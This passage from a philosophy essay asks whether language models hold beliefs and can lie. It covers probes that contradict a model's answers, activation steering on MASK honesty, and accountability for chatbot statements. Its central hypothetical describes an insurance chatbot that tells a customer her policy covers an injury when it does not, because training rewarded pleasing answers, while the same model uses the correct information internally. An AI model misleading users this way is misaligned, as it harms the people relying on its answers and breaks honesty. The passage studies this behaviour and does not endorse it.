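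The assertion view faces a further problem if a sincere answer has to guide what the model does. When a contrary representation guides the model instead, the answer is insincere, and the view no longer implies that Omar's model believes what it said. The view still applies when the contrary representation is idle, but functionalists already agree that an idle representation isn't a belief. So this test makes the assertion view defensible only by giving it the same account of the contrary representation as functionalism, its main rival.

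### Consequences for developers and users

A developer who accepts the assertion view can still set up an alert for cases where a probe contradicts a model's answer, and investigate each one without deciding whether to call the probe's finding a belief. Developers can also intervene on a model's activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that doing this raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, an improvement that would be just as useful if the model had no beliefs.

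But the choice of words could affect what people do next. Suppose Lena asks an insurance company's chatbot whether her policy covers skiing injuries, and it wrongly says yes. Nobody meant it to deceive her, but its training rewarded answers that customers liked. The company also uses the same model to set aside money for future claims, and the model sets aside nothing for skiing.

On the assertion view, with our original definition of sincerity, the chatbot honestly believed that Lena was covered. An engineer who hears this may try to correct the mistake by giving the chatbot the policy document again. That probably won't help, because the chatbot already uses the right information when it handles the company's money. The engineer needs to change what training rewards, and she would probably have looked there first if someone had told her the chatbot was misleading customers.

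The description could also shift blame. People tend to forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie, so the company would have reason to say its chatbot sincerely believed what it told Lena. It could also advertise a model that never lies, which would be true of every model on the crude version of the view. Customers would reasonably take this to mean much more.

The assertion view has one attraction for Lena, though. She can't inspect the model's activations, but she has a record of what it told her. She can ask what its answer was based on, compare the answer with the policy, and demand that the company honor or withdraw it. If a hidden belief counted instead, the company might try to disown an embarrassing answer by citing a probe result and saying the model had known better.

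This is a good reason to hold the chatbot, or the company behind it, to its word. On Marsili's account of groups, if the chatbot has authority to speak for the company, the company itself told Lena she was covered. Scale Labs also warns that a lying model could expose its owners to legal liability for misrepresentation.

None of this requires the chatbot to have believed what it said. We hold liars to their word too. Viebahn's definition explains how we can, since the doctor has to answer for saying "He's fine" even though she knows it is false. If being committed to a claim required believing it, a company could escape its commitments by showing that its chatbot had lied. Lena is better off if the chatbot's answer binds the company whatever the model believes, and if the developer can still investigate whether the answer was a lie.
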